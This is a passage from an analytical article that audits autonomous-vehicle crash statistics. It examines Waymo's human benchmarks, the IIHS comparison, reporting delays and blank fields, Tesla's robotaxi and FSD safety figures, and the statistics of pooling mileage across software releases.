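Without this correction, the human rate would be 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and the reduction would be 1 − 0.67/2.56, or about 74%. So roughly eight points of the 82% come from an assumption about unrecorded crashes. According to Waymo's 2025 release notes, the download files also include an "observed" comparison without the correction.

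It is right in principle to adjust the human crash rate for unreported crashes. A driverless-taxi company must report almost any crash in which someone alleges an injury, whether or not the police came, so leaving out the human equivalents would hold the cars to a stricter standard. Using one national figure for every city, taken from an NHTSA report about crashes in 2019, is harder to defend. The reduction would be 79% if 20% of injury crashes in Waymo's cities actually went unreported, and 86% if 45% did.

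Neither the airbag comparison, which gives 82%, nor the serious-injury comparison corrects for unreported crashes. Waymo's advantage over the average driver therefore doesn't depend on the 32%, though the exact size of the injury reduction does.

### The age of the human rate

Waymo kept the "2022benchmark" label in all six releases from September 2024 to September 2025, while its own data moved forward by a year. Its safety page, updated with data through June 2026, gives no year for the human rate but describes the human data as the same as in a 2024 paper by Scanlon and colleagues. This suggests that 2022 is still the base year for most cities. An auditor should check this against the names or contents of the current files.

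Newer data on human drivers are available. Scanlon and colleagues used data from 2023, then the latest complete year, in their study of driving times, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety used data on human drivers' crashes through the end of 2024.

The age of the benchmark makes only a modest difference for Waymo. If human drivers now have 10% fewer injury crashes per mile than in the benchmark year, Waymo's crash rate is 80% lower than theirs instead of 82%. If they have 20% fewer, it is 78% lower. The human rate would have to fall by almost two thirds before Waymo's advantage dropped to 50%. But an old benchmark could reverse the result for a system with a smaller advantage. A fleet that crashes 10% less often than people did in 2022 would be worse than people today if the human crash rate had since fallen by 12%.

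### The insurance institute's count

The July 2026 IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues is the main outside check on Waymo's numbers. Waymo raises the human crash count to include crashes that people don't report. The study instead reduces the driverless count to include only crashes that a human driver would have reported.

The researchers began with federal crash reports from Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies for 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, along with incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation switched off, or weren't really crashes. That left 736 crashes. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They always counted a crash as one that would be reported if an airbag deployed. They coded a crash as unlikely to be reported if someone complained of pain but left the scene.

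Only 22% of the 736 crashes passed this test. Waymo accounted for 89 of them, and 64 of those happened with no human driver. Only Waymo published its driverless mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company. Its 64 driverless crashes over about 50 million miles come to about 1.3 per million miles. That rate was 68% lower than the rate for human drivers in the same places, who covered 222 billion miles.

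The city results show where this differs from Waymo's own comparison.

| City | IIHS: crashes that people would report, 2021 to 2024 | Waymo: injury crashes, through June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 65% fewer |
| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 90% fewer |
| Austin | 4% more | 84% fewer |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the institute's percentages are slightly better for Waymo than the company's own. Austin had too few crashes for the institute's result to mean much. Most of the disagreement is about San Francisco.

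One likely reason is that the institute's main comparison includes crashes that only damaged property. Chen and colleagues point out that some California police agencies send the state only part of their records of such crashes, or none. The missing records make human drivers look safer and Waymo's advantage look smaller. Los Angeles is also in California, so this can't be the whole explanation unless San Francisco's records have larger gaps. Neighbourhoods may matter too, because the institute says it compared Waymo with drivers in the same locations but mentions no weighting within cities. If it did none, raising the human crash rate by the 38% that Chen and colleagues found for police-reported crashes in San Francisco would change Waymo's result from 35% fewer crashes to about 53% fewer.

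For injury crashes alone, the institute found 81% fewer, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The choice of outcome therefore seems to explain most of the gap between 68% and 82%. The close match is partly luck, because the two comparisons cover different years and define an injury crash differently. The person who complained of pain and then left would count as injured in Waymo's figures but probably not in the institute's. Still, researchers outside the company reached a similar result with a different method, which is better evidence than another Waymo release using Waymo's method.

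The institute's result depends on its researchers' judgment about which crashes were reportable. If they had counted ten more of Waymo's driverless crashes, the reduction would have been 63% instead of 68%.

### Average, attentive or professional drivers

All these comparisons use an average across human drivers, including those who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Critics object that a machine should have to beat a competent driver. Waymo answers that comparing its cars with the average shows how they change safety on today's roads, which is also how researchers evaluate other safety technology, such as automatic emergency braking.

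Waymo uses a stricter standard when it tests how well its system avoids collisions. It compares the system with a model of a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", meaning sober and already watching the hazard. Nobody can turn this standard into a crash rate, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state, and no real driver is always in it. A benchmark of sober drivers has the same problem, because official mileage figures don't separate drunk drivers from sober ones. Newer cars are easier to isolate, and a study of insurance claims has done so.

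The objection could still be right despite the missing mileage, but we can calculate how safe careful, sober drivers would have to be to match Waymo. They would need an injury-crash rate 82% below the average on the same streets. If their rate were half the average, Waymo's would still be 64% lower than theirs.

A third comparison is with taxi and ride-hailing drivers. It is relevant because someone who takes a Waymo would often have taken an Uber instead. Waymo says on its safety page that it knows of no public data good enough for this comparison, though it describes its service on the same page as "comparable to human ride-hailing services".

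In 2026 Open Plans, a New York advocacy group, and the Sam Schwartz Transportation Program attempted this comparison with New York data. They concluded that Waymo had a significantly higher rate of crashes involving death or serious injury than the city's for-hire drivers. City Journal, a policy magazine that favours allowing the cars in New York, published a reply that quotes their report's main figures.

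In the report, Waymo had 0.71 injury crashes of any severity per million miles nationally, compared with 2.15 for New York's taxis, Ubers and Lyfts. The report also found that Uber and Lyft drivers had slightly more injury crashes per mile than other New Yorkers, and that yellow-cab drivers had more still. Professionals may therefore be no harder to beat than average drivers on this outcome, though the city's stricter reporting rules for professionals may inflate their rate.

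The accusation rests on the most serious crashes. Waymo had 3 in 220 million miles, or 0.014 per million miles. New York's for-hire fleet had 16 in 1.75 billion miles, or 0.009 per million. Waymo's rate is about 1.5 times as high, but there are too few crashes to support that ratio. If the two fleets were equally safe, Waymo would have at least 3 of the 19 crashes about 36% of the time by chance. The report states that its data couldn't rule out a comparable rate, which is hard to reconcile with the word "significantly".

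City Journal's second objection is that the report defined serious injury differently for the two groups. For all New York vehicles, it used a broad category that includes concussions and fractures. For the for-hire fleet, it used a city category limited to injuries that threaten life or are likely to cause long-term disability. As a result, there were about 13 serious crashes for every fatal one in the city as a whole, but 16 serious crashes to 15 fatal ones among for-hire drivers. A gap that large is very unlikely to reflect a real difference in crashes, so the two categories must cover different injuries.

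City Journal then goes further than its evidence allows. It assumes that for-hire drivers have the citywide ratio of serious to fatal crashes, which would give them about 190 serious crashes instead of 16, and concludes that Waymo is about eight times safer. This corrects one mismatch but may introduce another, because the ratio uses the broad New York category, while Waymo's three crashes come from a narrower one, in which the police recorded a death or an incapacitating injury. Some Waymo crashes that caused a concussion or a fracture might also count as serious under New York's formula.

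Both sides also compare Waymo's record in one set of cities with human driving in a different set. The human injury-crash rate varies more than threefold among Waymo's five cities, so the difference between New York and Phoenix could easily be larger than the difference between professional and ordinary drivers.

Publishing New York's taxi and police data with consistent definitions, as City Journal has requested, would fix part of the problem. The other part is that Waymo hasn't driven enough miles. Even if the for-hire rate of 0.009 were exactly right and Waymo's true rate were 0.014, Waymo would need roughly four billion miles, about fifteen times its present total, to have a good chance of showing that its rate was higher.

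## Late, missing and withheld data

An analyst can do every step of a crash-rate calculation correctly and still get the wrong answer, because some crashes are missing from the count. Some reports arrive after the analyst has downloaded the file, and others arrive with blank fields. Companies can also ask the regulator to hide part of what they file.

### Four dates for every crash

Every reported crash has four dates: when it happened, when the company received notice, when the company filed its report, and when NHTSA published that report. Suppose someone crashes on May 20 with a Level 2 system switched on and goes to hospital. The carmaker hears about it from a lawyer on July 1 and files on July 6, and NHTSA publishes the report in mid-August. Anyone who counted May's crashes in July would have missed this one.

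For a driverless taxi, the crash date and the notice date are usually the same, but mixing them up still causes errors. In its first data release, Waymo listed the notice date instead of the crash date for three crashes, and it corrected them in October 2024. This kind of mistake can move a crash from June to July, which excludes it from an analysis that ends in June.

To allow for late filing, Waymo based each of its six releases from September 2024 to September 2025 on a federal file published 45 to 49 days after the end of the period covered. The report of a June crash that only damaged property is due by July 15, for example, so the mid-August file should contain it. The release notes date one of these files May 15, 2025 in one place and April 15 in another, and the file's name has the May date. The discrepancy matters because the monthly reports for March were not due until April 15,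 so a file from that day could have lacked some of them.

### Why the latest month looks too safe

Suppose a fleet drives 20 million miles a month and has 50 reportable crashes, or 2.5 per million miles. Soon after the month ends, only 40 of the reports are in the file, so the rate looks like 2.0 and the fleet seems to have become 20% safer. If past months had 80% of their reports in the file at the same age, an analyst can correct the count:

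$$\text{estimated crashes} = \frac{\text{reports filed so far}}{\text{share normally filed by that age}} = \frac{40}{0.8} = 50$$

Estimating what share of a month's reports has arrived so far requires old copies of the file. For each earlier month, the analyst finds the copy made when that month was as old as the latest month is now, then divides the number of reports it has for that month by the number in the current file. If those shares ranged from 70% to 90%, the estimated final count for a month with 40 reports so far would be anywhere from 44 to 57.

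Dividing the crash count by 0.8 doesn't help when nobody has filed any reports, because the result is still zero. Multiplying the miles by 0.8 instead gives the same rate for the 40 crashes and also works for a count of zero. The exact method described earlier gives a fleet with no reported crashes in a million miles an upper limit of about 3.7 crashes per million miles. If only 80% of the reports are normally in by then, the limit rises to 4.6.

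Serious crashes need a separate correction for reporting delays because companies must report them within five days, while reports of minor damage can take weeks. A recent month will therefore appear to have fewer crashes than it did, and those crashes will look unusually severe. Any change to the reporting rules, such as the one in June 2025, also makes shares calculated from earlier reports unreliable.

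Facts about a crash can also arrive late. In August 2024, Waymo filed a third version of a crash report, adding injuries of unspecified severity where it had previously listed none.

### No crashes, or no data

A crash count can be blank because no crashes happened or because the data is missing. Waymo's release with data through March 2025 contained no crashes in Atlanta but listed driverless miles there, so the blank meant zero crashes. Waymo had driven too little in the city to compare itself with human drivers. If mileage is missing, an auditor should treat a month with no reports as missing data until there is evidence that the cars were driving and that someone was filing reports.

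Until October 2024, Waymo counted an injury only if the federal report gave its severity, so it treated "Unknown" the same as "no injury". When the company read the narratives, it found four crashes in its earlier releases in which someone had reported an injury of unknown severity. It began to count them, along with two more from July 2024. Waymo thanked two outsiders, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, for questions that led to some of the changes in the new release.

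The corrected release had a new mistake in its downloadable list of crashes, which still used the old method and so marked eight injury crashes as having no injury. Waymo fixed the list on January 6, 2025, after 74 days. The rates on its website were correct throughout, but anyone who counted injury crashes from the list before the fix got eight too few. That was a serious error, because the fleet had driven a little over 20 million miles by then, which at today's rate would mean about 15 injury crashes in total.

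People could trace this mistake because Waymo keeps every old release online. If the company had replaced the list instead, someone who counted in November and someone who counted in February would have got different totals without knowing why. Tesla, by contrast, stopped publishing safety figures for its driver assistance for over a year and changed some of the earlier figures when it resumed, according to Electrek (2025), a news site about electric vehicles. Auditors should therefore save a dated copy of any file they use.

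### Best and worst cases for blank fields

Suppose a fleet has 100 crashes in 20 million miles. Twelve reports list an injury, 68 list none, and 20 leave the field blank. At best, none of the 20 crashes hurt anyone and the total is 12. At worst, all of them did and the total is 32. With *k* known injury crashes and *u* unknown ones among *n* crashes, the true share must satisfy

$$\frac{k}{n} \;\le\; \text{injury share} \;\le\; \frac{k+u}{n}$$

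The fleet's rate is therefore between 0.6 and 1.6 injury crashes per million miles. If the human rate is 2.0, the fleet's rate is 20% to 70% lower. Despite the missing data, this range supports a claim that the fleet has fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but not a claim that it has half as many. The range would be wider if it included chance variation.

Analysts often drop the blank cases instead, which here would give 12 out of 80, or 15%. This assumes the blank cases resemble the others, which may be wrong. For example, a company may leave the field blank because an ambulance took someone away and nobody found out what happened next. The bounds don't depend on this assumption, but they are useless when a field is blank in every report.

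### Comparing crash types without mileage

Most companies don't publish their mileage, so nobody else can calculate their crash rates. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, asked whether the crashes that do happen differ in type from those of human drivers, a comparison that doesn't require mileage. The data on human drivers came from NHTSA's Crash Report Sampling System, a national sample of crashes reported to the police.

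Most of the raw filings dropped out before the comparison.

| Step | Remaining |
|---|---|
| All filings on automated driving systems | 3,773 |
| Latest version of each report only | 3,336 |
| Driving system confirmed as engaged | 3,253 |
| Parking lots removed | 3,031 |
| Reports of the same crash merged | 2,668 |
| Cases removed because of their narratives | 2,450 |
| Crashes from 2021 to 2024 | 828 |
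| No human driver in the car | 576 or 456 |

Based on their narratives, 218 cases were excluded because there was no actual crash, the car was on private property, or the system was off. The next step removed about two thirds of the 2,450 crashes because the human data ended in 2024 and could not be matched to them. The results therefore describe the fleets of 2021 to 2024 and exclude Tesla's robotaxis, which began carrying passengers in June 2025.

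The last row has two numbers because companies describe driverless cars differently. Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise, General Motors' former driverless-taxi company, always entered a remote operator. Counting only "None" gives 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. Including remote operators adds 120 crashes, but a person may have been driving the car remotely in those cases. Jang reports results for both definitions.

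Tow data can also mislead analysts, who often treat a tow as a sign of a serious crash. Companies collect an automated car that can't resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. In the full set of 2,450 crashes, 791 involved a tow of the automated car alone and 159 a tow of the other vehicle, even though the automated car was usually the one hit. When Jang counted every tow as serious, reversing crashes seemed to make up ten times as large a share for automated cars as for human drivers. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no serious reversing crashes remained.

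Empty cars make automated crashes look milder as well. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes with human drivers. When the driverless car had someone on board, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. This estimate is imperfect because trips with passengers may take place on different roads and at different hours from trips without them.

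Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read the narratives and sort the crashes by type. Companies write these narratives and often leave out facts that they enter elsewhere on the form. The model classified 18 of 241 injury crashes as too minor for a police report because their narratives didn't mention the injury. The same happened with 20 of 112 airbag crashes and 237 of 512 crashes in which the form named a police agency. The model's output also tended to follow the company's account. According to the form's contact fields, the automated car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of them. Jang therefore used the form instead of the narratives to decide who hit whom.

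Two differences between driverless cars and human drivers held up under every definition of a driverless car and of a reportable crash. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the range was 0.19 to 0.56. Both ranges include the cars with remote operators. The single-vehicle result is firmer because the model put too many crashes in that category, so correcting its errors makes the difference larger. The form can't confirm the turning result in the same way, and one rough check without the model didn't rule out an equal share.

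Comparing the shares of different crash types can't show whether a fleet is safe. Suppose single-vehicle crashes make up 20% of human drivers' crashes but only 10% of a fleet's. If the fleet crashes three times as often per mile, it still has 50% more single-vehicle crashes per mile than human drivers. The shares also have to add up to 100%, so a reduction in one type of crash makes every other type look more common. For Waymo, studies that used mileage also found large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes, which supports Jang's results. No such check exists for companies that don't publish their mileage.

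### Tesla's robotaxi crashes

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin with an employee in each car as a safety monitor. For almost a year, it was the only company in the federal file on automated driving that withheld all its crash narratives, marking them as confidential business information. Tesla argued that it would "suffer financial harm" if they were published because competitors could use them to judge its progress, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. Waymo and Zoox published their crash narratives even though they face the same competition.

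Outsiders could only count the crashes. Tesla had reported nine by November 2025, and its earnings report implied about 500,000 miles of driving, so Electrek calculated one crash every 55,000 miles. Boshouwers, in *Tesla’s Robotaxis 4 Times More Accident-Prone than Human Drivers*, explains that the "four times" comes from comparing this with Electrek's estimate of one human crash every 200,000 miles. Police records suggest one every 500,000 miles, but Electrek lowered that figure to allow for unreported crashes.

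Chance alone doesn't explain the difference, since the 95% interval for nine crashes runs from one every 29,000 miles to one every 121,000. The human figure is the weak part of the comparison. One crash every 500,000 miles is close to the national rate when counting crashes, but a fair comparison counts crashed vehicles, which gives about one every 300,000 miles. The correction for minor crashes that people don't report is also only a guess, while Tesla has to report almost any contact.

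In May 2026 Tesla refiled its reports with the narratives readable, and they show that most of the nine crashes were minor. In five of them, another road user ran into the Tesla, including a pedicab that clipped its mirror. In the other four, the Tesla hit a dog, a metal chain, a trailer hitch and a fence. Two of the nine crashes caused an injury. If those two are the only ones police would have recorded, Tesla's record roughly matches the 1.7 crashed vehicles that the national human rate predicts over that distance. If police would have recorded four, Tesla's record looks worse, but the difference could still be due to chance. The safety monitors may also have prevented some crashes, so these numbers are weak evidence of how safe the software is on its own.

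Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) gives a later count. Fortune (2026) relayed Electrek's updated estimate of one crash every 57,000 miles, which has the same weaknesses.

The narratives, unlike the counts, also show that in two of the 17 Tesla robotaxi crashes up to March 2026, the system got stuck and a remote operator took over and drove the car into something. Remote staff at other companies typically advise the software but don't drive, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Electrek (2026) reported a third such crash, in Houston, and pointed out that nobody can calculate a rate for these crashes because Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take over.

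The narratives of robotaxi crashes in September 2026 were still readable. By November the federal file held 43 Tesla robotaxi reports, up from 22 in July, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. The fleet was growing quickly, so the increase doesn't show that the cars became more dangerous.

In July 2026, Tesla answered its critics by citing more than 380,000 robotaxi miles without safety monitors and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). "Notable" is not a category in the federal file, and the distance was short. At the human rate that Tesla later used, people would have had about 1.1 injury crashes over those miles, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had none about a third of the time.

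Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, published in October, is much stronger evidence. It covers 3.11 million miles driven without a monitor from January 22 to October 18, 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* lists no injuries, no airbag deployments and no pedestrians or cyclists struck. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes and 4.1 crashes with an airbag deployment. If the robotaxis crashed at those rates, the chance of no injury crashes over that distance would be about 1 in 9,000, and the chance of no airbag deployments about 1 in 60. The lack of crashes with pedestrians or cyclists means little, because Tesla expected human drivers to have only about half a crash of that kind.

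The main doubt is whether the count was complete. Tesla published the report three days after the period ended, and nearly nine tenths of the miles came after its July figure. A passenger who felt pain in October might not have complained by then. The October figures also leave out a September crash in Dallas. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces the filing, in which the car drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour with two riders on board, one of whom "alleged they sought medical care". Tesla classed it as a minor injury with hospitalization. The crash may have been left out because a safety monitor was in the car, which an auditor could check in the driver-type field of the federal file. If it belongs in the count, Tesla's cars had one injury crash against 9.1 expected, which is still 89% fewer, though the interval would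 allow a reduction as small as 39%.

### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla also sells two Level 2 systems: Autopilot, designed for highways, and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also works on city streets. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla accounts for about 85% of the industry's Level 2 crash reports, nearly 4,000 crashes. Lambert accepts that this doesn't mean the systems are unusually dangerous, since Tesla's customers probably drive more miles with driver assistance than anyone else's. Tesla also learns of more of its crashes because its cars notify the company automatically.

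For these crashes, Tesla still withholds nearly every narrative, along with the software version and whether the car was inside its operating domain. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost no narratives. Lambert identifies some of the fatal crashes by matching the city, vehicle and time in the federal file with local news, but this method can't reveal the software version or what the system did. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla withheld the reasons in both reports.

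The public therefore relies on Tesla's own statistics. Critics objected that the company's older quarterly reports on Autopilot compared mostly highway driving with human driving on all roads. In those reports, the distance between crashes for Teslas driven without Autopilot also rose by 58% between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, but fell by 34% between the second quarters of those years. Drivers are unlikely to change that much in such a short time, so the swings probably came from a change in the data or the method.

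In November 2025, Tesla published separate figures for FSD. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* gives 2.9 million miles between major collisions, while *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading* gives 5.1 million. The smaller figure probably covers only off-highway driving, because it is nearly six times the human figure given with it, and Tesla claimed "5x fewer off-highway collisions". By February 2026, Tesla had counted 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one every 5.3 million, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. Electrek reports Tesla's figure for the average US driver as one every 660,000 miles.

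Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet* explains that a major collision is one that sets off an airbag or a similar restraint. Hitting a pedestrian often sets off neither, so a fatal crash can be missing from Tesla's count. Tesla includes a crash only if FSD was on within the five seconds before it, which leaves out some crashes that fall inside the federal order's 30-second window. The company publishes results for a rolling 12 months and gives no injury counts.

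The average for US drivers is a poor comparison for Tesla drivers. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, notes that the average US car is more than 12 years old, and calls Tesla's report "marketing puffery". Tesla concedes that unreported crashes, differences in reporting and the mix of vehicles may push the US average up or down, but argues that the improvement is still large enough to matter. Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who has published peer-reviewed studies of Autopilot, told The Verge that he puts "very little faith in these numbers" because of Tesla's past deceptions.

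Road type alone can create a large false advantage. Suppose a system and human drivers both crash once per million miles on highways and four times per million elsewhere. If the system does 90% of its driving on highways and people do 40% of theirs there, their overall rates are 1.3 and 2.8, so the system looks 54% safer even though it is equally safe on each type of road. Comparing them separately on each type of road avoids this error. They also need to be compared within driver age groups, because young drivers crash more often and may be less likely to own a new Tesla.

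Tesla itself published a better comparison to support approval in Europe. Its *Article 39* dashboard, named after the European rule that allows exemptions for new technology, compares FSD with Teslas that people drive manually with safety features such as automatic braking switched on. For North America in 2025, EVWire reports 45% fewer major collisions on highways, 69% fewer on main roads, 50% fewer on urban roads and 40% fewer on local streets. These reductions are substantial, but much smaller than the "9x fewer" (89% fewer) that Tesla was advertising in November 2026. Even this comparison has one large gap, because drivers choose when to switch FSD on and may switch it off when conditions look difficult.

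The European results are based on less data. Tesla reported no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance" in 793,000 miles of testing by its engineers. At its North American rate, it would expect only 0.15 major collisions over that distance, so having none is hardly informative. Among European customers, Tesla's claimed advantage fell from 5.2 times over 65 million kilometres to 4.1 times over 102 million. If the comparison rate stayed the same, the advantage in the newest 37 million kilometres was only about 3 times.

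The most recent criticism is a blog post, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), which found that crashes with airbag deployments in Tesla's Level 2 reports rose by 160% on highways and 186% elsewhere between the first nine months of 2025 and the same period of 2026. Motorhead argues that the crashes grew faster than the mileage. But the federal count includes Autopilot and uses the 30-second window, so dividing it by Tesla's FSD miles would not give a crash rate for FSD alone. The share of FSD miles driven off highways also rose from 36% to 42% in a year, which would raise the overall crash rate even if the software drove exactly as before. Tesla could settle the argument by publishing monthly mileage for each system and type of road.

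## Software updates, new cities and pooled mileage

Waymo's 271.3 million miles come from many software releases, several types of vehicle and five cities. The crash rate for all of them together is an average weighted by mileage:

$$\lambda_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_v m_v \lambda_v}{\sum_v m_v}$$

Here $m_v$ is the number of miles that version *v* drove and $\lambda_v$ is its crash rate. Suppose the newest release has driven 5% of the miles and has three times the crash rate of each older version. The pooled rate is then only 10% higher than the older versions' rate, although every car on the road may now be running the new release.

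### Waymo's case for pooling

Waymo has other arguments for pooling besides the shortage of crashes in any smaller subset. It correctly points out, for example, that its fleet has grown so quickly that recent miles make up much of the total. An analysis that Waymo (2026) published on March 19 covered just over 170 million miles, so about 100 million of the present 271.3 million are newer than the data in that analysis.

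Waymo also points out that pooling is common in vehicle safety research. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, for example, often groups several manufacturers when it studies a technology such as automatic emergency braking. Those studies estimate how much a technology has helped on average, and pooling suits that purpose better than it suits judging whether a fleet is safe this month. A fault in one carmaker's braking software affects that carmaker's models, but Waymo can update its whole fleet within weeks, so a new fault can affect nearly all of its driving at once.

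Waymo relies on pre-release tests to check that a new release is safe, and the case for pooling depends on those tests too. A pooled crash rate is a fair or even cautious guide to current safety if risk has stayed level or fallen from one release to the next, but it is too optimistic if risk has risen. The pooled rate alone can't show whether risk has risen. If Waymo's injury-crash rate had doubled between April and June 2026, its overall reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would have fallen only from 82% to 78%.

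### One quarter on its own

Subtracting the totals through March 2026 from the totals through June gives the figures for those three months. The crash counts below are calculated from the rates and mileages Waymo published for each city.

| City | Miles, April to June (millions) | Injury crashes through March | Injury crashes through June | Injury crashes, April to June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 11.6 | 46 | 52 | 6 |
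| San Francisco Bay Area | 15.3 | 47 | 55 | 8 |
| Los Angeles | 15.3 | 47 | 58 | 11 |
| Austin | 5.3 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Atlanta | 3.2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| All | 50.7 | 156 | 183 | 27 |

The rate for the quarter is 0.53 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.71 for all mileage up to March. The 95% interval for the quarter's 27 crashes runs from 0.35 to 0.77, so the fall could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the newer software crashes more often. The quarterly rate is better evidence about current safety than the pooled figure, which stayed at 82%.

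The quarter provides less evidence about serious injuries. Waymo's advantage over human drivers grew from 47 fewer serious-injury crashes to 55 fewer, while its own count stayed at about three. In the new miles, Waymo therefore had roughly no serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had eight. The exact interval for a count of zero reaches up to 3.7, which is 46% of eight. On its own, the quarter shows only a reduction of more than roughly 54%, which is a much weaker claim than 95%.

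The estimate of eight expected crashes is also doubtful, because Waymo changed the human benchmark between the two releases. The human rate for serious-injury crashes fell from 0.23 to 0.21 per million miles overall, and from 0.44 to 0.39 in San Francisco. Waymo applied the new rates to all its miles, so subtracting the earlier release's total from the later one's also removes some expected crashes from the years before April. Multiplying each city's new miles by its June benchmark gives about 11 expected crashes instead of eight, which would support a reduction of at least two thirds.

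The change is probably because the taxis now drive in different parts of each city. The March page gives March 2025 as the end date for its file of miles by district, while the June page gives June 2026. If the earlier date isn't a misprint, the March benchmark used weights that were a year old. An auditor should check Waymo's release notes for an explanation before subtracting one page's figures from the other's.

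The crash counts can change between releases too. Austin's total stayed at 11 although the cars drove another 5.3 million miles there. At the city's earlier rate, the chance of no new crashes over that distance is about 2.5%. It may be luck, which is less surprising given that any of five cities could have shown such a result, or Waymo may have reclassified an old case while adding a new one. Comparing the two downloadable crash lists case by case would show which. The count of zero serious injuries is also provisional, since the newest crashes are the most likely to lack a police report so far.

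The comparison is firmer if it starts one release earlier, with the March 19 analysis. In that analysis, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer serious-injury crashes over 170 million miles, which also implies about three crashes. If none of those crashes has been reclassified, the cars have since driven about 100 million miles without a serious-injury crash, a distance over which human drivers would have had about 21. That supports a reduction of at least 82% for recent software alone.

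### How many miles a new version needs

Suppose an auditor gives a new release no credit for older miles. If its true crash rate is *λ* per million miles, the chance that it drives *m* million miles without a crash is $e^{-\lambda m}$. That chance drops to 5% when *λm* reaches 3, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. The crash-free distance needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below *λ* is therefore

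$$m = \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

For serious injuries, with a human rate of 0.21, this comes to about 14 million miles. (The 3 is for a one-sided limit. The two-sided interval used for the quarter uses 3.7 instead, which gives 18 million.) Waymo's fleet drove about 3.9 million miles a week between April and June, so a release running in every car could pass this test in under four weeks. One serious crash would raise the requirement to 23 million miles.

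Deaths are much rarer. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND introduced this calculation to the debate about driverless cars in their 2016 report *Driving to Safety*. US roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so they concluded that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its death rate was no higher. Waymo would need about 16 months to drive that far at its present pace, and would probably have replaced the software several times by then. Its total mileage is now close to 275 million, but Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths.

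Even 275 million miles is a minimum. Estimating a fleet's death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also puts the distance needed for rare events in the billions of miles, and proposes simulation as a way around it. Dangerous events are far more common in the simulated traffic than in real traffic, and the calculation corrects for this. If the simulation makes a sudden cut-in 1,000 times as common, for example, a crash that follows from it counts as a thousandth of a crash. An outside tester could estimate a new release's crash rate this way before it carries anyone. The estimate depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave, so road data would still have to confirm it.

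### Giving old miles less weight

Older miles are seldom worthless, because a new release usually shares most of its software with the one before. A Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior belief about the rate and updates it with new data, can count them in part. Let *w* be a weight between 0 and 1. With $c_{\text{old}}$ crashes in $m_{\text{old}}$ million older miles and $c_{\text{new}}$ in $m_{\text{new}}$ million newer ones, the discounted rate is

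$$\lambda_w = \frac{w\,c_{\text{old}} + c_{\text{new}}}{w\,m_{\text{old}} + m_{\text{new}}}$$

The estimate is the pooled rate when the weight is 1 and uses only the new data when the weight is 0. To get an upper limit on the rate, the analyst can start with a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible. Updating that prior with the weighted data gives a gamma distribution with shape $1 + w\,c_{\text{old}} + c_{\text{new}}$ and rate parameter $w\,m_{\text{old}} + m_{\text{new}}$.

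For Waymo's serious-injury crashes, the older data are three crashes in 220.6 million miles and the newer data are none in 50.7 million.

| Weight on miles before April 2026 | Estimated rate per million miles | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.029 |
| 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.041 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.059 |

Discounting lowers the estimate here because all three crashes are old, but it raises the upper limit because less evidence remains. All three upper limits are well below the human rate of 0.21, so the choice of weight doesn't matter for this claim. For a smaller fleet, it could change the conclusion, and an auditor should report the weight at which that happens.

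The method assumes that the old and new versions have similar crash rates, and *w* expresses how similar. Crashes are too rare to estimate *w* from the data, so someone has to judge it from what the update changed. The assumption fails if the update introduced a new fault, and the older miles contain no evidence about that fault, whatever their weight.

### The school buses

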